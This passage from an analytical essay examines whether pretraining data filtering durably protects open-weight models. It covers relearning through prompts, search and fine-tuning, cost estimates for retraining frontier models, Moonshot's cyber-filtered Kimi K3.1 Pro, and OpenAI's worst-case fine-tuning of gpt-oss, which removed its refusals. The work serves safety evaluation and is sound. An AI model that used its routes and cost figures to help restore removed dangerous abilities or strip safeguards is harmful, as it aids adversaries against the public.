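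Wei wrote that removing only the most specific information had fairly small effects, and that broader filtering had mixed results. Doing better would probably have meant removing so much biology and chemistry that the models became much less useful to scientists. Wei also expected the problem to grow as AI systems use tools to do their own research and rely less on what they have memorised. Anthropic had also tried filtering but did not get enough assurance from it. The company preferred separate classifiers that screen conversations, which it can update when someone finds a way around them.

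In a forum discussion of the statement, a co-author of *Deep Ignorance* pointed out that Wei hadn't said how thorough the filters were, whether the tests resembled textbook questions or realistic work by agents, or whether Anthropic had run all of the experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones. The published experiments with 6.9-billion-parameter models had lowered scores on weapons-related questions to near chance without much harm to general biology knowledge. These objections are fair, but they mostly concern how well filtering removes knowledge, and the point about tools would apply even if the filter were perfect.

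Another participant argued that a model that can search the web and reason about what it finds could still learn a dangerous subject, even if its weights contained no trace of it and no amount of prompting or fine-tuning could make the model reveal it. To prevent that, a developer would need to train the model not to use its tools for harm, or monitor what it does, and a developer who could do either reliably wouldn't need the filter.

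The last step is too strong, because no developer has a perfectly reliable monitor, and two imperfect defences can be better than one. It also assumes that the developer runs the model. The co-author's main defence of filtering was that an open-weight model has no monitor and that users can easily train away its refusals. A filter may therefore be the only defence such a model has. That is a good argument for filtering open-weight models, but the filter still isn't sufficient, because the same users can connect the model to any search tool they like.

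*Deep Ignorance* answered this in a footnote, arguing that if a search tool can find the information, a person could use the tool directly, so the model would add little. O'Brien withdrew that argument in the fall of 2026 in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, a running series of forum posts, calling it a product of the chatbot era. As a counterexample, O'Brien wrote, "I know how to code, yet I still get tremendous uplift" from a set of AI agents that run experiments around the clock. The agents contribute labour, speed and judgement as well as information.

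On this view, the help a filtered model can give depends less on the facts it lacks than on how well it works with facts in general, which is the ability developers are trying hardest to improve. O'Brien now thinks aggressive filtering may work for a time but will stop working as models improve, and worries that the original paper painted "a too rosy picture". A robust defence would have to stop an open-weight model both from learning the subject and from reasoning about it in a prompt. O'Brien thinks the obstacle is more a lack of scientific understanding than a failure to scale up known techniques.

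The erosion argument is more serious when the model learns from the prompt than when it learns from fine-tuning tokens. A larger filtering gap doesn't help, because the adversary never has to close it. But the argument depends on suitable documents existing. If the dangerous material is hard to find, a search tool will have trouble finding it too, and the model will then have to work it out.

### Working out what nobody supplied

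When O'Brien announced *Deep Ignorance* in 2025, a commenter asked whether a model could reconstruct removed knowledge from general principles. Someone could describe the effect they wanted without naming the subject, and a model with enough physics and chemistry might derive the rest. The commenter argued that preventing this would require removing the general science or weakening the model's reasoning, either of which would spoil it for other uses. The commenter conceded that the models of the time were poor at this sort of invention, but that is much less reassuring now than it was in 2025.

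In the 2026 discussion, one participant argued that perfect removal is impossible in principle, because people worked out every existing dangerous technology once and a capable enough reasoner could do so again. The participant added that such reinvention might be very hard in practice, because the internal features a model uses to recognise an idea when reading may be mostly different from those it uses to produce the idea when writing. A model that never learned to produce anything like the missing idea might have far more trouble inventing it step by step than its general ability would suggest.

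*Deep Ignorance* offers a little evidence on half of this. Its open-book questions were multiple-choice, so the filtered models only had to recognise the right answer. They evidently had enough of the features for reading, but the experiment didn't test whether they could also write a correct explanation from scratch.

Marosi and Antal's chess models were not trained to predict replies to check. They could still identify good replies, but often failed to recognize that other moves were illegal. So a model that isn't trained to produce something can have a specific defect even if it otherwise understands the subject well. A subject with fewer clues in the remaining data would be a much harder test of reconstruction.

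Even a model with excellent reasoning can't derive every detail of an experimental science. The answers to many questions in biology depend on how a particular organism behaves. When several theories fit everything the model knows, someone has to run an experiment to choose between them. An agent that can order materials or control laboratory equipment could get the experiment done, but that takes time and money and gives people more chances to notice.

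### Facts, fluency and practical skill

Isolated facts that someone has written down are the easiest removed knowledge to restore through the prompt. The open-book test showed that filtered models can use such a fact from a single passage without a wider grasp of the subject. The same facts are among the hardest to reconstruct, because little else in the training data implies them. A fact that appears only in documents the adversary can't get is therefore fairly safe from both routes, but mainly because the documents are secret, since the filter only keeps the model from revealing the fact.

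Broad fluency in a subject is harder to supply in a prompt than isolated facts. An expert draws on thousands of facts at once and knows which of them matter, while a model that looks up each fact separately may not detect that one is missing. The Kalamang results suggest that a single book can provide useful but incomplete fluency. A model can probably work out more of this fluency by reasoning than it can isolated facts, since much of it consists of principles shared with related subjects. Longer context windows and better search would also make fluency easier to supply, and neither requires a larger model.

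People write down only part of a practical skill. A model can follow a good protocol in its prompt, and the *CL-bench* tasks on carrying out procedures measure something like this. But a prompt can't supply the adjustments that experienced laboratory workers make by hand and never record. Filtering doesn't remove those adjustments either, because they were never in the training text. The unfiltered baseline therefore lacks this part of the skill nearly as much as the filtered model does, and any protection comes from the difficulty of the work.

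## From small experiments to frontier models

In the studies that retrained filtered models of several sizes, the largest model had 5 billion parameters. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2026, has 2.8 trillion, according to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*. That is 560 times as many. The widest range of sizes in a single study, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters in the protein models, spans a factor of 375. Predicting results for frontier models, the most capable of their time, therefore requires extrapolating the measured trends over a wider range than any one study has tested. It also requires allowing for changes that the small experiments left out, such as better training methods and cheaper chips.

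### What filtered models know before retraining

Most relearning studies set the target at the level of an unfiltered model of the same size, so the target changes with model size. For an adversary with a fixed target, the filtered model's knowledge before retraining matters first, and it increases with model size.

In the protein study, filtering out viral proteins slowed this rise but didn't stop it. Maiwald and colleagues found that as models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, scores for predicting the effects of viral mutations rose by 0.071 in the filtered models and by 0.196 in the unfiltered ones. Both had started with almost the same scores, so the filter prevented nearly two-thirds of the gain from the extra size.

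The filter's effect varied widely between virus families. At 3 billion parameters, it lowered the score by 0.342 on retroviruses but by only 0.018 on the family that includes influenza. Judging by this test, an adversary interested in the influenza family would have had almost nothing to relearn. The filtered model may have generalized to the missing family from other proteins, which a larger model would presumably do better. Or the unfiltered model may have learned little about the family, in which case a gap between filtered and unfiltered models could still appear as models grow. Maiwald and colleagues note that models of this design are relatively poor at viral proteins, which is consistent with the second explanation.

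Filtered language models also improve. Rathi and Radford's document-filtered model with 1.8 billion parameters was about as good at medical text as an unfiltered model with 330 million. If losses follow the power laws used earlier for the compute slowdown, a filtered model trained with compute *C* has the same medical loss as an unfiltered one trained with

C_eq = C / slowdown ∝ C^(β/α)

Suppose again that β is half of α. A hundredfold increase in *C* then raises both the slowdown and *C*_eq tenfold. The filtered model gets better at medicine even as it falls further behind its own baseline, so the larger slowdown can be mistaken for stronger protection. Starting from a slowdown of 30, the filtered model would catch up with the original 1.8-billion-parameter baseline after a 900-fold increase in compute, at about 54 billion parameters, which is small by the standards of 2026.

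These curves can't continue forever if the target depends on facts that can't be inferred from the remaining text, because the loss on those facts should level off. A large filtered model could therefore pass a danger threshold with little or no retraining if the threshold requires mostly general understanding, but might never reach one that requires unpublished details. Nobody has established which kind of threshold applies to the subjects developers worry about.

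### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot provided a rare comparison at frontier scale in October 2026, when it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an improved version of Kimi K3. The company had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data so that the open release would not extend what freely available models can do. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that a version trained with this material included solved 90.5% of the tasks in Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws. The released model solved 81%, and the original K3 had solved 33.3%.

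The removal lowered the model's score by 9.5 percentage points compared with the uncut version, doubling its failure rate. But the uncut version is a baseline that moves with each new model. Against K3, which is a fixed baseline, the loss is small. The uncut version scored 57 points higher than K3, and the released version kept 48 of those points, or 83% of the improvement. Anyone can therefore download a model twice as good as K3 at this test.

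This is not a fair test of pretraining data filtering. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that Moonshot cut security-related data from two later stages: mid-training, which follows the main pretraining run and uses more selective text, and reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. The new model builds on the same base as K3, so it could still hold whatever K3 had learned about security from the web. Moonshot also kept its general coding tasks, and much of the skill a model needs to navigate a program also helps it to attack one. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether filtering can limit abilities so closely tied to useful ones, and give hacking and cyber defence as their example.

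The comparison involves no retraining either, so it doesn't measure a relearning margin. No public test of how much fine-tuning would restore the missing 9.5 points seems to have appeared in the first month after Moonshot published the weights. The base model probably knew a good deal about security, so restoring them could well take less fine-tuning than the model's size suggests, but that is a guess.

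The answer also matters less than usual because, by Moonshot's count, DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test. An adversary who wanted more than 81% could get about half of the missing points by switching models, without training anything. One model's relearning margin protects the public only up to the level of the best unprotected model the same adversary could use. According to Maier, Moonshot used a similar comparison to justify its release, arguing that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months.

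### The price of a billion tokens

A rough estimate of what it would cost to retrain a frontier model needs a number of tokens. One billion is a reasonable round figure, since the largest protein model needed between 0.8 and 1.3 billion, and the attack in *Deep Ignorance* used 0.3 billion without fully succeeding. By the usual formula, training a model with a trillion parameters on a billion tokens takes

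6 × 10¹² × 10⁹ = 6 × 10²¹ operations

or 6,000 exaFLOPs. At the protein study's prices, that costs about $20,000.

This figure assumes a dense model, in which every token passes through all the parameters. Many of the largest open-weight models are sparse. They contain many sub-networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them, so their computation depends on the number of active parameters, the ones each token uses. Kimi K3 activates 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters.

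| Model | Active parameters | Computation for a billion tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 1 trillion parameters | 1 trillion | 6,000 exaFLOPs | $20,000 |
| Kimi K3 | 104 billion | 620 exaFLOPs | $2,100 |
| Sparse, 1 trillion parameters | 40 billion | 240 exaFLOPs | $800 |

So Kimi K3 would cost about a tenth as much to retrain as a dense model with little more than a third of its parameters. Developers have good commercial reasons to keep the number of active parameters low, so we can't count on bigger models being more expensive to retrain.

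All three figures assume a single successful run by someone who already has the data and knows the right settings. They also assume H100 chips running at 34% of their peak speed for $4 an hour, though sparse models often use chips less efficiently than dense ones.

The assumption of a billion tokens is the weakest. Maiwald and colleagues suggest that since the computation needed for recovery rose with model size, it "could plausibly become a substantial obstacle" for much larger models. Their figures give very different estimates depending on which model sizes are used to set the trend. Between 650 million and 3 billion parameters, the computation needed for recovery on the phage group rose roughly as model size to the power of 0.7 to 1.2. Extending that trend to a dense model with a trillion parameters gives a cost of between $3,000 and $65,000. Between 150 million and 650 million parameters,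 the power was 1.5 to 1.9. If that steeper trend held from 3 billion parameters onward, the cost for the trillion-parameter model would be between $320,000 and $4.5 million.

Neighbouring stretches of the same curve can therefore give answers that differ by a factor of more than a thousand. Neither answer is a forecast, and both come from proteins, whereas in the filtered medical models the number of tokens hardly changed with model size. But even the highest figure is within reach of a government or a large criminal organisation, so filtering alone could become an obstacle to individuals and small groups but probably not to either of those.

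### Prices, methods, data and skill

The developer of an open-weight model can't change it after release, so the cost of retraining that model can only fall. If the price of computation halves every two years, a run that costs $20,000 today would cost $5,000 in four years. For newer models, growth in size pushes the cost back up. If models released four years from now had three times as many active parameters and still needed a billion tokens, retraining one would cost $15,000. The margin in dollars would have shrunk by a quarter, even though retraining took three times as much computation.

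Better training methods could lower the cost further. Patel and Han estimated that between 2019 and 2025, better model recipes, which include the architecture and the optimizer, reduced the computation needed to reach the same performance in pretraining by a factor of 3.7, and better data reduced it by a factor of 12. If fine-tuning benefited from the recipes as much as pretraining did, six more years of similar progress would cut the $20,000 to about $5,400. Nobody has tested that assumption, and their estimates come from small models and easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks. The gain from better data would help an adversary less than its size suggests, because most of it comes from selecting ordinary web text well, and someone relearning a narrow subject doesn't have trillions of tokens about it to choose from.

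The supply of data may matter more than either. O'Brien and colleagues estimated that good fine-tuning material would cost tens of thousands of dollars, and that cost needn't rise with model size. At that price, data and computation would cost about the same for the dense trillion-parameter model, while data would make up nearly all of the cost for a sparse one. Synthetic rewriting could stretch a small collection of documents, but someone would still have to obtain the originals.

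Restricting the data is therefore a more promising way to raise the total cost than making each token more expensive. The protein study gives some support for this. When Maiwald and colleagues filtered out only some virus families, a model with 650 million parameters became worse at predicting proteins from those families and hardly any worse on the others. Data from related viruses didn't make up for the missing families. If fine-tuning works the same way, an adversary who can't get data on one family couldn't easily substitute data on its relatives. But the sequences of most viruses are already public.

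The skill required is harder to price. Retraining every weight of a model usually takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, including inactive ones. For Kimi K3, that is about 45 terabytes, the combined memory of 560 H100s. At the utilisation assumed above, those chips would process a billion tokens in under an hour, so the bill would still be about $2,100. But renting 560 connected chips and keeping them all working on one job is much harder than running a small model on two. Methods that change only a small share of the weights need far less memory, though they may restore less of the removed knowledge.

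Maiwald and colleagues mention that some adversaries may lack the ability to fine-tune a language model. That barrier is probably getting lower, since fine-tuning is largely a programming task. Moonshot reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro solves 65.7% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, within a point of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The strongest open-weight models could therefore help with some of the work of retraining them. They would be less help in judging whether the retraining worked, which takes someone who understands the removed subject.

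### Progress that does not come from size

Kimi K3.1 Pro became far better at hacking without a larger base model. Maier reports that Moonshot attributes the improvement to security content and security tasks in the later stages of training. Any forecast that measures progress by parameter count would miss gains like this.

Pretraining has also been improving in ways that model size alone may not explain. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the losses of 13 of the company's base models on a fixed sample of its code. He proposed in the same post, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, that developers use this measure to compare models and set shared safety standards. Cotra and Denain (2026) then analysed the trend for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that loss fell by about 0.022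 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or seven times as fast.

The cause of the jump is uncertain. In *gw's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. On this account, the jump combines two years of accumulated research with a delayed increase in scale, and the new rate won't last. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a METR employee who thinks that much of the acceleration in AI research comes from using computation more efficiently. Both could be right, and if either is, the models improved partly for reasons that a trend across parameter counts wouldn't capture.

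If loss falls faster, a filter's protection could end sooner. Suppose a filter leaves a model's loss on the forget domain 0.1 above its baseline's, and that the loss of later filtered models on that domain falls as fast as OpenAI's loss on code. They would reach the original baseline's level in four and a half years at the old rate and in under eight months at the new one. However, filtered models improve more slowly on the forget domain than on other subjects. On viral mutations, the filtered protein models improved 36% as much as the unfiltered ones. At 36% of the new rate, reaching the baseline would take almost two years. These figures are only illustrative, because predicting code is a different task from knowing virology and nobody outside the companies can measure these models' loss on the forget domain.

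Loss also leaves out much of what makes recent models capable. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve science problems and write code. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A filtered model that has learned to reason at length could make better use of the related knowledge it still has, and might also learn more from each document it reads, in the prompt or in fine-tuning. If the reasoning mostly helps with mathematics and code, it might do neither.

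No relearning study covers these changes, for practical reasons. Pretraining the same frontier model with and without a filter would be very expensive for its developer, and outside researchers don't know the recipes. The studies that vary size also keep the recipe as constant as possible so that any trend can be attributed to size. None of them trained its models with the kind of large-scale reinforcement learning that produced o3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro.

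The closest thing to evidence is Glarou and Jaggi's comparison of optimizers, in which the newer one halved the number of tokens their smallest filtered model needed for retraining. They switched optimizers for both pretraining and fine-tuning, so the result doesn't show whether the change in pretraining made the model easier to retrain or the change in fine-tuning made the attack better. An adversary who can fine-tune with the newer optimizer would benefit equally in either case.

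### Retraining the model before its release

Before OpenAI released its two open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers retrained the larger one to be as dangerous as they could make it and measured the result, so they didn't need to extrapolate a margin. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an adversary who couldn't build such a model from scratch but had technical expertise, suitable data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. At the prices above, one million dollars would pay for about 50 billion tokens of ordinary fine-tuning on a dense trillion-parameter model, nearly 40 times the longest run in the protein study.

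The researchers used reinforcement learning, with specialised training in biology and in cybersecurity. They also trained away almost all of the model's refusals without harming its general ability. In biology, the retrained model answered written questions well but remained worse than human experts at finding faults in laboratory protocols. It beat OpenAI's o3 by one point on one of the company's biology tests and did worse on the others. On tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, it scored about as well as o3 on average and three to five points higher than DeepSeek's R1 with web access.

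OpenAI had judged that o3 was below its High capability level, at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that the retrained gpt-oss did not reach High capability in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. On most of the biology tests, some other open-weight model already did about as well as gpt-oss, and OpenAI decided to release gpt-oss.

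The study also tested mild filtering. OpenAI had cut several biology datasets in gpt-oss's pretraining data by about half, but had not done so for o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability. After both models were trained not to refuse, gpt-oss was no worse at biology than its general ability would predict, so halving the data had made no visible difference. This is weak evidence about thorough filtering, because a model can learn most of what a collection of overlapping documents contains from half of them. Wallace and colleagues add that adversaries may also gain little from restoring the removed text, since removing it had so little effect.

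For assessing a particular release, this test has advantages over a relearning margin. It uses a fixed target, so no one has to pretrain an unfiltered version of the model. It reflects everything that makes the model capable, including reinforcement learning, and the retrained model could search the web while it worked on biology. A model that exceeds the threshold without retraining would fail this test, but it could still have a comfortable margin when measured against a moving target. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls worst-case testing under adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step before an open-weight release. It also recommends that developers consider other modifications, such as editing the weights directly or merging models.

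The result still goes out of date. Wallace and colleagues used OpenAI's best methods of 2025, and anyone who still has the weights in 2028 can use that year's methods. They also fine-tuned only their own model, so they underestimated what adversaries could do with the other models they compared it to. If a model stays below the threshold after millions of dollars of retraining, its developer still can't tell from that how close the next model will be. The developer would have to repeat the exercise for every release, and few developers have OpenAI's money or training tools.

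### Reasons to expect larger or smaller margins

The best argument that margins grow is that the filtering gap widens with model size and training. Strict filters left larger models further behind in both medicine and proteins, and in the protein models the gap was still growing when pretraining ended. Maiwald and colleagues stopped after 150,000 steps, compared with 500,000 for the original models of that design, and expect longer training would have increased the effect. Frontier developers train for far longer than academic teams can. Each fine-tuning token also takes more computation on a larger model. With suppression during pretraining, larger models needed many more tokens to match their baselines on medical articles, so developers may find other ways to make relearning harder that work better at scale.

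These trends would have to be very strong to matter. Sparse models weaken the link between size and computation, and falling prices can offset the extra computation that larger models still need. With a million dollars, an adversary could afford 50 billion tokens on a dense trillion-parameter model, or more than a trillion on a sparse one with 40 billion active parameters, compared with the one billion assumed above. For such an adversary, the number of tokens needed would have to grow far faster than it did in any of the medical experiments with ordinary filters.

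The argument that margins are shrinking is strongest when the target is a fixed level of capability. Filtered models improve on the forget domain as they grow, so they have less left to relearn even if nothing else changes. Larger models also seem to learn more from each example and from whatever leaks through the filter. Better methods add to these gains without a larger model, and someone can also put the removed documents in the prompt. The gap between a filtered model and an otherwise identical unfiltered one has been growing, but none of these trends depends on that gap.

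This argument is less convincing for knowledge that can't be inferred from related subjects, because an adversary without the documents has nothing to fine-tune on. Sample efficiency could reduce the number of examples needed from thousands to a few, but never to zero. A developer who wants protection to last several model generations has more reason to rely on the scarcity of the data than on the cost of training on it.
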